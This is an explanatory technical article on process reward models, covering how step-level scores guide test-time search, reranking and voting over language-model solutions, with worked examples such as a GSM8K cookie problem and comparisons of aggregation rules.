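# Process reward models as guides for test-time search and reranking

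## How a model that scores reasoning steps can steer another model

A language model can write many different solutions to the same problem because it draws each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. Some of those solutions will be right and some wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that reads a solution and scores each step. After training, a system can use these scores to pick one solution from a batch, or to stop a bad one before the first model has finished writing it. Both uses steer the first model's output only by choosing which text to keep, and leave the model itself unchanged.

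The generator is the model that writes the solution. A step is a part of the solution that gets its own score, usually a line or a paragraph. For an agent, a model that acts in a web browser or a code repository, a step is one action. "Verifier" is a broader term for any model or program that scores all or part of a solution without access to the correct answer.

### A wrong second step

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Suppose a generator writes the solution below instead. The scores are invented for illustration.

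| Step | Are the steps so far correct? | Will the solution end at 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen cookies. | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 2. A dozen is 10, so 8 dozen is 80 cookies. | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3. 80 cookies among 16 people is 5 each. | 0.03 | 0.01 |

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the finished solution a single score, perhaps 0.02 in this example. That is low enough to reject the solution, but it doesn't show that the mistake is in the second line. A PRM scores each step, so the drop after step 1 locates the mistake. A search program can then keep the first line and have the generator write a different second one.

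Step 3 is hard to label. Eighty divided by 16 is 5, so the step follows from what precedes it, but it belongs to a failed solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of individual steps ill-defined once an error has occurred, because later steps inherit the error. The paper therefore labels prefixes, each consisting of the problem plus all the steps up to some point. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the solution continues, so training a PRM on these labels amounts to teaching it to find the first error.

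### Two things a step score can mean

The two columns of the table measure different quantities, and researchers use the name PRM for models of either. With x for the problem and s₁ to sₜ for the steps so far, they are:

- correctness = Pr(steps 1 to t contain no error, given x and s₁ … sₜ)
- value = Pr(the final answer is right, given x and s₁ … sₜ, if a given generator writes the rest)

A value function estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. In the work Uesato, Kushman and colleagues reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the ORM, read after each step, estimated this chance, while the PRM estimated whether the steps so far were correct. Usage has not settled since. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "PRM" for a model of step correctness and notes in a footnote that others use it for a value function.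 *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), from the same month, defines the score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far.

The distinction between correctness and value hardly matters in the cookie problem, because both scores drop sharply at the same line. It does matter for the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Rewriting it as x = (x² + 6)/5 is a valid first step, so its correctness is 1. But its value may be low, because x is now on both sides and a weak generator may keep rearranging terms until it reaches its length limit. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is equally correct and almost solves it.

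In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), human labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the first phase, solutions continued from steps the labellers had accepted, and they often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but didn't get much closer to an answer. The labels therefore carry some information about progress as well as correctness, and anyone training on them has to decide whether neutral counts as good or bad.

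The scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got 12, which is right. The line about days should get a low correctness score but not a low value score, since the solution was on its way to the correct answer.

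It also follows from the definitions that true correctness can never rise as a solution grows, while value can rise or fall, and that value depends on the generator. A strong model may well recover from x = (x² + 6)/5 where a weak one would not, so the same prefix has a different value for each model but the same correctness.

Value is much easier to label than correctness, which largely explains its popularity. If the generator finishes a partial solution 20 times and reaches the correct answer 3 times, the estimated value is 0.15. No human has to read the solutions, provided that the training problems come with known answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this method and notes that correctness and value "could be orthogonal". It cites DuaShepherd, a model with separate outputs for correctness and value, which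 did better than value scores alone.

"Orthogonal" looks too strong for arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM, trained only on final-answer labels, agreed with human labels of step correctness 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally, and they warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents contrary evidence from worked examples in which an ORM's step scores fluctuate and track errors poorly, but it gives only two such examples and proposes a rival method.

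In principle, a search program should use value to decide which partial solution deserves more computation, while a reader who has to rely on the argument needs correctness. Changes in value give a rough measure of correctness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges a step by taking the score at its end and subtracting the score at the end of the previous step. In the table, the drop from 0.85 to 0.07 would identify step 2 as the faulty step.

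### Coverage, and finding the right sample

Scoring is useful because generators can often solve problems that they usually get wrong. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, 16 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, so at least one is correct about 81% of the time. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct.

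Coverage, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is correct, limits the accuracy that selection can reach to 81%. Picking an attempt at random is right only 10% of the time, so any improvement beyond that depends on how the answer is selected. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer, does not help if a particular wrong answer turns up in 30% of the attempts, because drawing more samples only makes that answer more likely to win.

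The 81% also holds only for a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time. A generator that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has the same average success rate, but its coverage stays at 10% however many samples it draws.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how wide the gap can get. They drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems harder than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best of their selection methods, which included majority voting and a reward model, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Their reward model was a general-purpose one that scored whole solutions, so the result does not show how much of the gap a PRM would have closed.

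The gap mostly closes when a program can check solutions. In the same study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites attached. But for 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code.

Some of the coverage on mathematics may be luck. The coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and it probably didn't reason its way to all of those answers. Brown and colleagues checked the larger Llama model by reading 105 of its correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, and judged over 90% of them to be validly reasoned. On the problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong.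 For that model, then, the rare correct solutions usually differ from the wrong ones in their steps, and a step scorer could detect that difference.

### What the scores are for

One use of a process reward model (PRM) is reranking, in which the generator finishes a batch of solutions, the PRM scores them and the program returns the best. The step scores for each solution must first be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct to estimate the chance that the whole solution was free of error. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained their PRM to estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step. They used only the last step's score, because by then the solution is complete and the score estimates whether its answer is right.

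Pruning applies the scores before solutions are finished. The generator proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the resulting partial solutions, and the program drops the weak ones before the generator extends them. The method has spread beyond mathematics. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a model reasons step by step to write a software test that will expose a bug. The search keeps the three highest-scoring paths after each round and takes the test from the best finished path. Pruning is riskier than reranking in one respect, because a low score for a good partial solution removes every solution that would have continued from it.

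The scores can also help decide how many solutions to sample. If one of the first four scores very high, drawing more may be a waste; if all four score badly, it may be better to continue or to give up. This relies on the scores reflecting difficulty, and there is some evidence that they do. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Snell and colleagues sorted problems into five levels of difficulty by averaging verifier scores over 2,048 samples per problem. They used the levels to choose a search method at a fixed budget, not to set the number of samples, and they did not count the computation needed for those 2,048 samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) develops a planner for allocating computation when the verifier is imperfect, and cautions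 that the planner aims at a benchmark's definition of correctness, which may be flawed.

Comparisons between these uses depend on the generation budget, which limits sampling per problem to a number of complete solutions or a number of tokens (word fragments). Snell and colleagues count sampled solutions, and multiply that count by k + 1 for a method that generates k extra steps ahead before judging each step. Running the verifier also takes computation, so a budget that counts only the generator's output understates the computation used by methods that call the verifier often.

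### From grade-school sums to reasoning models

Cobbe and colleagues observed that a model writing a solution from left to right could not correct itself, so one mistake could ruin the rest. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered in a single attempt, but accuracy began to fall when the verifier ranked more than 400 solutions. One known flaw was that the labels counted bad reasoning as correct when it happened to reach the right answer.

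To address that flaw, Uesato and colleagues had human annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Reranking with the resulting PRM left 14.1% of final answers wrong, practically the same as the 14.8% with an ORM. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues published about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems, and their PRM was clearly better than the ORM at selecting solutions. They attribute the different result to scale. In their own experiments, a little step feedback also did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better than outcome feedback as its quantity grew. But labelling at that scale is expensive, and Snell and colleagues found the published labels largely ineffective for their own generator. They trained on sampled continuations instead, so their PRM predicted the value of each step.

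The generators have changed as well. Pan and colleagues connect the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning with the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's models. Much of this training rewards a model when a simple rule confirms its final answer, and does not score the steps in between. A reasoning model trained this way writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and checks and corrects its work along the way. It may write that a dozen is 10, correct the error two lines later and still reach the correct answer, 6, so a wrong step is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it was in 2021. Because the model now does some of the checking that an outside verifier used to do, a PRM is worth using only if it helps more than spending the same compute on longer reasoning by the generator.

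## Choosing a verifier that can guide a search

To prune well, a search needs a verifier that ranks the most promising partial solutions highest, and a verifier that scores finished solutions accurately may still do this poorly.

### Correctness, expected success and progress

A correctness score can remove partial solutions that contain an error, but it cannot choose between two error-free ones, such as the factored and the merely rearranged forms of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A value score can choose between them, and Snell and colleagues used one to guide beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. But value depends on the whole partial solution, so a bad step after a good start can outscore a good step after a poor one.

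*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that can keep two partial solutions. Solution A has a 0.60 chance of ending correctly, and solution B has a 0.30 chance. The generator proposes three next steps for each. The last column adds the chance of ending correctly after the step to the change the step made in that chance.

| Next step | Value before | Value after | Progress | Value + progress |
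|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| B2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Ranking by value keeps A3 and A1, even though A1 made its solution worse, and drops B entirely. Ranking by the last column keeps A3 and B1. A1 is still slightly more promising than B1 on its own, but the reason to keep B1 is exploration. The program can hold only a few partial solutions, so it is better to keep a second route that is improving than two versions of the same route.

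In the full method, progress comes from a second model, called the prover:

- progress of step t = (prover's success rate after step t) − (prover's success rate before step t)
- search score = generator's value after step t + α × progress, where α is a chosen weight

A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this progress. The prover is needed only to produce the training labels, so it does not have to run during search.

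The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover fails from almost any partial solution, so its success rate stays near 0 whatever step the generator takes. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any partial solution, so its success rate also barely changes, and a step that merely restates the question scores about 0, the same as a useful step.

Setlur and colleagues build suitable provers from the generator itself, by sampling K solutions and returning the best. With perfect selection, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the generator's own chance of success. If p is 0.10 after one step and 0.30 after another, the gap between the prover's chances after the two steps is 0.20 for K = 1. For K = 4 the chances are 0.34 and 0.76, and the gap grows to 0.42. For K = 32 they are 0.97 and nearly 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. In experiments on a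 2-billion-parameter (2B) generator, K = 4 did best among values from 2 to 32. A stronger prover can also be worse when it is a separate model. A 27B generator gained more from a 9B prover than from a 27B one. Broadly the same steps must also help both the prover and the generator, since a step that only the prover can exploit is no use to the generator.

The team tested PAVs on Gemma models fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search with a PAV was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N (reranking N complete solutions) with an ORM. It reached the same accuracy with 5 times less compute for the 2B generator, but only 2 times less for the 9B and 1.5 times less for the 27B. (Another passage of the paper gives 10, 10 and 5 times.) These comparisons change both the verifier and the search method, but two others on the 9B model help separate their effects. Beam search with a PAV was 8 times more compute-efficient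 than beam search with a value-only PRM, and reranking 128 complete solutions with the PAV gained about 4% over the ORM. Progress scores therefore seem to help, and more during a search than after it.

Progress estimates are noisy, however. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a step as good if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before it. The resulting verifier scored 75.2 on *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding the first wrong step in a worked solution. Requiring that the success rate not fall at all lowered the score to 72.3, below the 73.2 from ignoring progress and accepting any step from which some continuation succeeded.

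### Putting different solutions on one scale

Beam search compares steps across different paths as well as steps that continue the same partial solution, but a PRM's scores may support only the second kind of comparison. PQM, for instance, is a PRM trained to rank the steps within one solution. Adding the same amount to every score in that solution preserves the ranking, so the training does not put different solutions on a common scale, and a 0.7 on one path may not mean the same as a 0.7 on another.

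Conditional reward modelling, the method that *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes, tries to fix the scale by giving every score the same probabilistic meaning. The model predicts h(t), the chance that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The score of a partial solution is then the chance that it is still sound:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

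In the cookie problem, suppose that h is 0.02 for the first step, 0.90 for the line that treats a dozen as 10, and 0.05 for the division of 80 by 16. The division has a 0.95 chance of introducing no new error, so a program that used only this latest figure would keep it. S(t) is 0.98, 0.10, and 0.09 after the three steps, so it still reflects the earlier mistake.

Training raises the final S for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. It also teaches the model where each failed solution went wrong. Without the labels for these locations, accuracy at choosing from 128 solutions on MATH500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, fell from 56.6% to 38.2%.

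To test comparability, the researchers pooled solutions to different problems into one list and measured how well each verifier ranked the correct ones at the top. On a scale where 1 is perfect, conditional reward modelling scored 0.801 on MATH500 and an ordinary PRM 0.781. Search only needs scores to be comparable within a problem, so the beam search results are more relevant. With Qwen2.5-3B as generator and verifiers built on a 7B mathematics model, conditional reward modelling reached 64.1% on MATH500 at 100 samples, against 60.1% for the ordinary PRM and 61.1% for PQM. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, it did no better than PQM (41.0% against 41.3%). Each beam search figure is the best of three beam widths, chosen by accuracy on the test problems themselves, which inflates the results for all the methods.

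The common scale also has a drawback. Since no factor exceeds 1, S(t) can only stay level or fall, as a correctness score does. A risky but useful step lowers a partial solution's score, while restating the question leaves it unchanged. The paper calls S(t) the likelihood of reaching the correct answer, but S(t) cannot rise when factoring the quadratic makes a correct answer more likely.

### The cost of writing out a check

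The verifiers described so far read a solution once and output scores. A generative verifier first writes a check of the solution, and its score is the probability it then assigns to a verdict such as "Yes".

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier called ThinkPRM on 1,000 written checks. An open reasoning model wrote the checks, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched human step labels, about 8,000 labels in all. ThinkPRM beat single-pass verifiers trained on roughly 100 times as many labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It was trained only on mathematics, but it also led by 8% on a set of science questions and 4.5% on programming problems. The training was necessary because, without it, reasoning models asked to check a solution sometimes looped, or solved the problem again and never gave a verdict. Changing a few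 words of their instructions could also move their scores by 3–4 points.

GenPRM, a verifier by Zhao and colleagues, writes an analysis and a short Python script for each step, then runs the script and reads the output before judging the step. Its 7B version scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a model trained on the same 23,000 examples without the written reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. With eight checks per step, a version trained on analysis alone scored 78.8, and the full version, which also runs code, scored 80.5.

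Verifiers can also reach such scores without writing out their reasoning. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a single-pass verifier of the same size, scored 73.5 after training on about 344,000 examples. *ScalePRM* (2025) built both kinds of verifier from one 14B model, and the single-pass version scored higher, 67.5 to 65.7. Written reasoning seems to reduce the need for training data more reliably than it raises accuracy.

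Tools can fix small models' weakness at arithmetic. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, had a 1B model check calculations with three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell steeply as the calculations grew longer. In their method, the verifier writes a program to redo the calculation. A solution that fails this check scores 0, and a PRM or a generative verifier ranks the others. On MATH500, a 1B generative verifier with the code check beat an 8B one without it. However, correct solutions that the check wrongly rejects cannot be recovered, and accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest problems.

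Kang and colleagues also counted tokens. A solution took 574 on average, one written check 4,431, and the code 611. We can use these figures to calculate how many solutions fit in a fixed budget, here the 36,761 tokens that 64 unchecked solutions would use.

| Verifier | Tokens per solution, with its check | Solutions within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 574 | 64 |
| Single pass and code check | 1,185 | 31 |
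| One written check | 5,006 | 7 |
| One written check and code check | 5,616 | 6 |
| Eight written checks, averaged | 36,023 | 1 |

The table omits the small amount of computation a verifier needs to read a solution. According to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), generating N solutions and writing M checks on each takes N(1 + M) long generations in general, while using a single-pass verifier takes N generations and N quick reads.

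Searching step by step requires even more computation for verification, because the verifier has to judge unfinished solutions too. Each ThinkPRM check uses between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If every check started afresh, a search with 16 candidates at each of 10 steps would need 160 checks, or 160,000 to 800,000 tokens per problem. GenPRM avoids some of this computation by reusing its analyses of earlier steps and writing only about the newest one.

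Checking solutions uses compute that could instead generate more samples. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared generative verification of whole solutions with majority voting. With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 MATH problems, and 32 checks per solution, verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute for the checks was included, verification needed 8 times as much total compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much for a 3.8% gain over voting's best result. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar crossover on a set of contest problems, where voting did better on a small token budget and GenPRM did better on a large one.

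This evidence suggests using a single-pass verifier when compute is limited, plus a code check if the generator often miscalculates. Written checks make sense once extra samples stop helping. In Singhi and colleagues' experiment, voting reached that point at around 128 solutions.

### Do step-error benchmarks predict search results?

Most of the verifier scores above come from ProcessBench, so it matters whether a high score there means a better search. The score is F1 = 2ab/(a + b), where a is the verifier's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and b is its accuracy at finding no errors in sound ones. A verifier that accepts every solution scores 0 because its a is 0.

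*ProcessBench* uses a threshold to turn a PRM's numerical scores into yes-or-no verdicts. This discards the differences among accepted steps, which are the only information a search has for ranking candidates that are all sound. A verifier could score perfectly and still be unable to tell the factored quadratic from the useless rearrangement. The result also depends on how scores are read out of the model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested the same models two ways and got a higher F1 from scoring only the current step than from scoring everything up to it. A search that scores the whole partial solution would not be using the scores that produced the higher F1.

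*PRMBench* (2025) covers more kinds of fault, including redundant steps, circular logic and missing conditions, with 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems. The best model at its publication scored 68.8, against 83.8 for humans. The benchmark is contaminated for many PRMs because they train on the step labels from Lightman and colleagues that were used to build it. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from its PRMBench results for that reason. PRMBench, too, tests how well models detect faults. *MPBench* (2025) points out that testing a PRM as a search guide requires groups of candidate steps and branching solutions, which these benchmarks do not adequately provide.

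Some results nevertheless suggest that verifiers with high benchmark scores also do well in search and reranking. ThinkPRM led both on ProcessBench and in guided beam search on MATH500, and GenPRM beat the other verifiers tested at picking solutions to two sets of contest problems.

*Linking Process to Outcome* reports a counterexample to the idea that verifiers with higher ProcessBench scores select better answers. It ranked the same MATH500 solutions with the released GenPRM and with its own plain single-pass PRM, a 3B model trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatic step labels. The plain PRM picked a correct solution from 8 samples 54.2% of the time, and GenPRM did so 50.8% of the time. With 16 samples, both got 55.2%. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' ProcessBench table, verifiers trained on Math-Shepherd score only 29 to 32, while GenPRM-7B scores 75. The plain PRM is not in that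 table, and the paper was promoting a competitor to both verifiers, so this is one result to set against several. Still, a gap of more than 40 points on ProcessBench should have given GenPRM some advantage in selecting answers, and it had none in this comparison.

Even a verifier that reranks finished solutions well may not guide search well. The same paper tested an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers alone. When choosing among 128 finished MATH500 solutions, it scored 53.0%, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM. In beam search with 100 samples, it scored 52.6%, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary PRM, although the base models and generators differed between the two experiments.

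Researchers increasingly report a verifier's ability to find errors separately from its ability to select solutions. *SCAN* (2025) gives results for ProcessBench and for choosing among eight solutions, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports selection results for three generators. A low ProcessBench score is a reason to doubt a verifier but not to reject it, and a lead of a few points means little.

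### A test before use

A better test uses the search's own generator to solve held-out problems with known answers, because results on another model's solutions may not carry over. A tester could sample eight solutions to each of 200 such problems and cut every solution off a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. The generator then finishes each partial solution 16 times, and the tester records how often it reaches the right answer. Finally, the tester pairs partial solutions to the same problem, cut at the same point, and counts how often the verifier gives the higher score to the one with the higher success rate, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

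The success rates are estimates. With 16 continuations, the standard error can reach 0.125 for one rate and about 0.18 for the difference between two, so a pair should count only if its rates differ by at least 0.4. The experiment takes 76,800 continuations, or about 22 million tokens if solutions are as long as those of Kang and colleagues. That is a lot for a single experiment but little for a system that will answer questions every day.

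The eight solutions supply pairs from different paths. Beam search also compares candidates that share everything except their last step, so testing it requires pairs of this kind, with their results reported separately. The scores also need to come from the same rule that the search will use, whether that rule takes the latest step's score, the lowest step's score or the product of the step scores.

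An overall average can hide the failures that matter, so the verifier's results need to be split by step depth and problem difficulty. Early steps are usually harder to judge. Difficulty can be measured by the share of complete solutions the generator gets right. Voting already handles the problems the generator usually solves, so the verifier can help most on hard problems, where it may be least reliable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found that an untrained judge model caught fewer errors on harder problem sets. Hard problems also need more continuations. If the generator has a 5% chance of success from some point, 16 continuations from there will all fail 44% of the time.

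The last split is by problem type, with at least one type that the verifier's training data did not cover. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), weighting 25 votes by verifier scores raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.0% on olympiad problems but lowered it from 47.8% to 43.6% on CsQA, a question-answering set. *LSR-Ben* (2026) offers logic and science problems for this purpose. However, its evaluation tunes each PRM's threshold on examples from the same domain, so its figures may be higher than a PRM would achieve on a new type of problem without that tuning.

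A verifier that passes should then guide a real search on the same problems. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) evaluated its reward model by the final accuracy of the searches it guided, and found that a model trained only on final answers could help to choose steps. The baseline should be majority voting with the same total number of tokens, including any that the verifier generates. With 200 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this test can detect a bad verifier but can't distinguish between two good ones.

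## Selecting among finished solutions

The basic form of reranking is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independently generated solutions. With a PRM, the result depends on the rule that turns step scores into one solution score, and on whether solutions with the same answer are ranked separately or have their scores combined.

### From step scores to a solution score

Suppose a generator writes four three-step solutions to one problem, and a PRM scores each step. The table below uses invented scores, and its last four columns show common ways of combining them.

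| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Solution 1, with the answer 18, ranks highest by last score, product and average, but solution 2, with the answer 24, ranks highest by minimum. The rankings differ because these methods give different weight to the 0.60 in the middle of solution 1. How much weight it should get depends on what the scores mean and on how errors behave.

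The last score, which Snell and colleagues used, suits value scores because the final 0.97 already accounts for the doubt about step 2. If each score judges only the newest step, the 0.97 is the chance that step 3 follows from step 2, and there is still a 40% chance that step 2 is wrong.

Ranking solutions by their lowest step score suits work in which one error ruins everything after it. The scores must be comparable between steps, but they don't have to be true probabilities. The method's weakness is that it ignores the number of doubtful steps, so a solution whose only doubtful step scores 0.80 ties with one that has ten steps at 0.80.

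Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. The product is the probability of an error-free solution only if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps are. This follows from the chain rule of probability and does not require errors to be independent. But if each score already covers all steps so far, multiplying them counts doubt about an early step again at every later step. The product also favours short solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, while 20 steps scored at 0.98 each have a product of 0.67.

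Averaging the step scores lets good steps make up for a bad one. Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86, which beats ten steps at 0.85. Ranking the first solution higher is reasonable only if the generator tends to repair its mistakes or the low score was probably the verifier's error.

Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum using a PRM that could also label a step neutral. When they counted neutral steps as correct, the product solved 78.2% of problems and the minimum 77.6%. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. The highest and lowest results differ by only four problems out of 500, so the choice between these two rules hardly mattered there. They did not report results for the last score or the average, and ranking all four rules would require a broader test, such as a later comparison of aggregation rules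 on 23 datasets.

### Pooling scores by answer

Solutions 3 and 4 lose under every rule in the table, but both give 20 as the answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. With the last scores, 20 gets 0.65 + 0.60 = 1.25, which beats 0.97 for 18 and 0.80 for 24. The answer 20 also wins if the minimum, product or average is used as the weight. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, also picks 20 because two of the four solutions give it.

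Voting works when incorrect solutions reach different answers. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so agreement between two independent solutions is evidence that both are right. Agreement is not evidence if the solutions share a mistake. For example, if half of the solutions to the cookie problem treat a dozen as 10, they will all answer 5 cookies each.

Weighted voting also needs better scores than best-of-N, because it uses their sizes as well as their order. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves the choice the same. For instance, squaring the last scores in the table keeps solution 1 on top, but it changes the weighted voting totals to 0.94 for 18 and 0.78 for 20, so the winner changes from 20 to 18.

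The same researchers found that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker generators and for hard problems unlike those in the PRM's training data. If most scores are close to 1, most solutions have nearly the same weight, and weighted voting gives almost the same results as majority voting.

### Choosing from 1,860 solutions

The 78.2% above comes from a 2023 experiment that did much to establish PRMs as rerankers. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to write one step per line and sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the set now known as MATH500. A PRM and an ORM, also built from GPT-4, each chose one solution per problem.

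| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM, best of 1,860 | 78.2% |
| ORM, best of 1,860 | 72.4% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% |

The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. Weighted voting with the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve on best-of-N.

But the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training set consisted mostly of solutions that had reached a wrong answer but scored well with an earlier PRM. The ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions, all ordinary samples. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the data, the team ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. The large PRM replaced the human labellers, and the team trained three kinds of verifier on identical solutions. The first kind learned from the large PRM's label for each step, the second from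 its label for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

The verifiers trained on step labels were the best at picking a correct solution from 500 candidates, whatever the size of the training set. Verifiers trained on verdicts about the whole solution also did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. So the usual ORM is at a disadvantage partly because its labels mark flawed solutions as correct when they reach the right answer, and partly because its labels do not show where the mistake is.

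The PRM outperformed the ORM at all five difficulty levels. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, but the PRM's did not. The ORM's accuracy fell because a larger batch was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored above the correct ones.

A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. The generator simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about two in 1,860, yet the PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution. A vote would almost certainly have chosen a more common wrong answer. The PRM also made mistakes. In one probability problem, it missed that a solution had counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they do not indicate how often the PRM succeeds or fails in these ways.

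The team also tested the methods on 234 questions from school examinations released after GPT-4's training data was collected (the paper's text gives the number as 224). With 100 solutions per question, the PRM chose correctly on 72.9%, the ORM on 63.8% and majority voting on 61.3%. The ORM's small advantage over voting came entirely from contest mathematics, where voting scored only 32.8%. Voting beat the ORM on calculus (80.0% to 68.9%), chemistry and physics, so using a mediocre verifier can be worse than using none.

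Not all later PRMs were this reliable. *ProcessBench* reported at the end of 2024 that existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The paper's own PRM, simply fine-tuned on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, did better.

### Where more votes stop helping

Majority voting often improves a good deal on a single attempt, and then it stops improving. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value, of a distribution. For one problem, let p(a) be the chance that a single solution ends in answer a. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a), by the law of large numbers. The vote therefore settles on the answer with the largest p(a), and over a whole benchmark:

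- limit of voting accuracy = share of problems whose most probable answer is correct

This limit does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more cannot raise it. When a problem's most probable answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and each solution has a 40% chance of reaching the right one.

| Solutions sampled | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one solution is right |
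|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 11 | 25% | 99.6% |
| 101 | 2% | nearly 100% |

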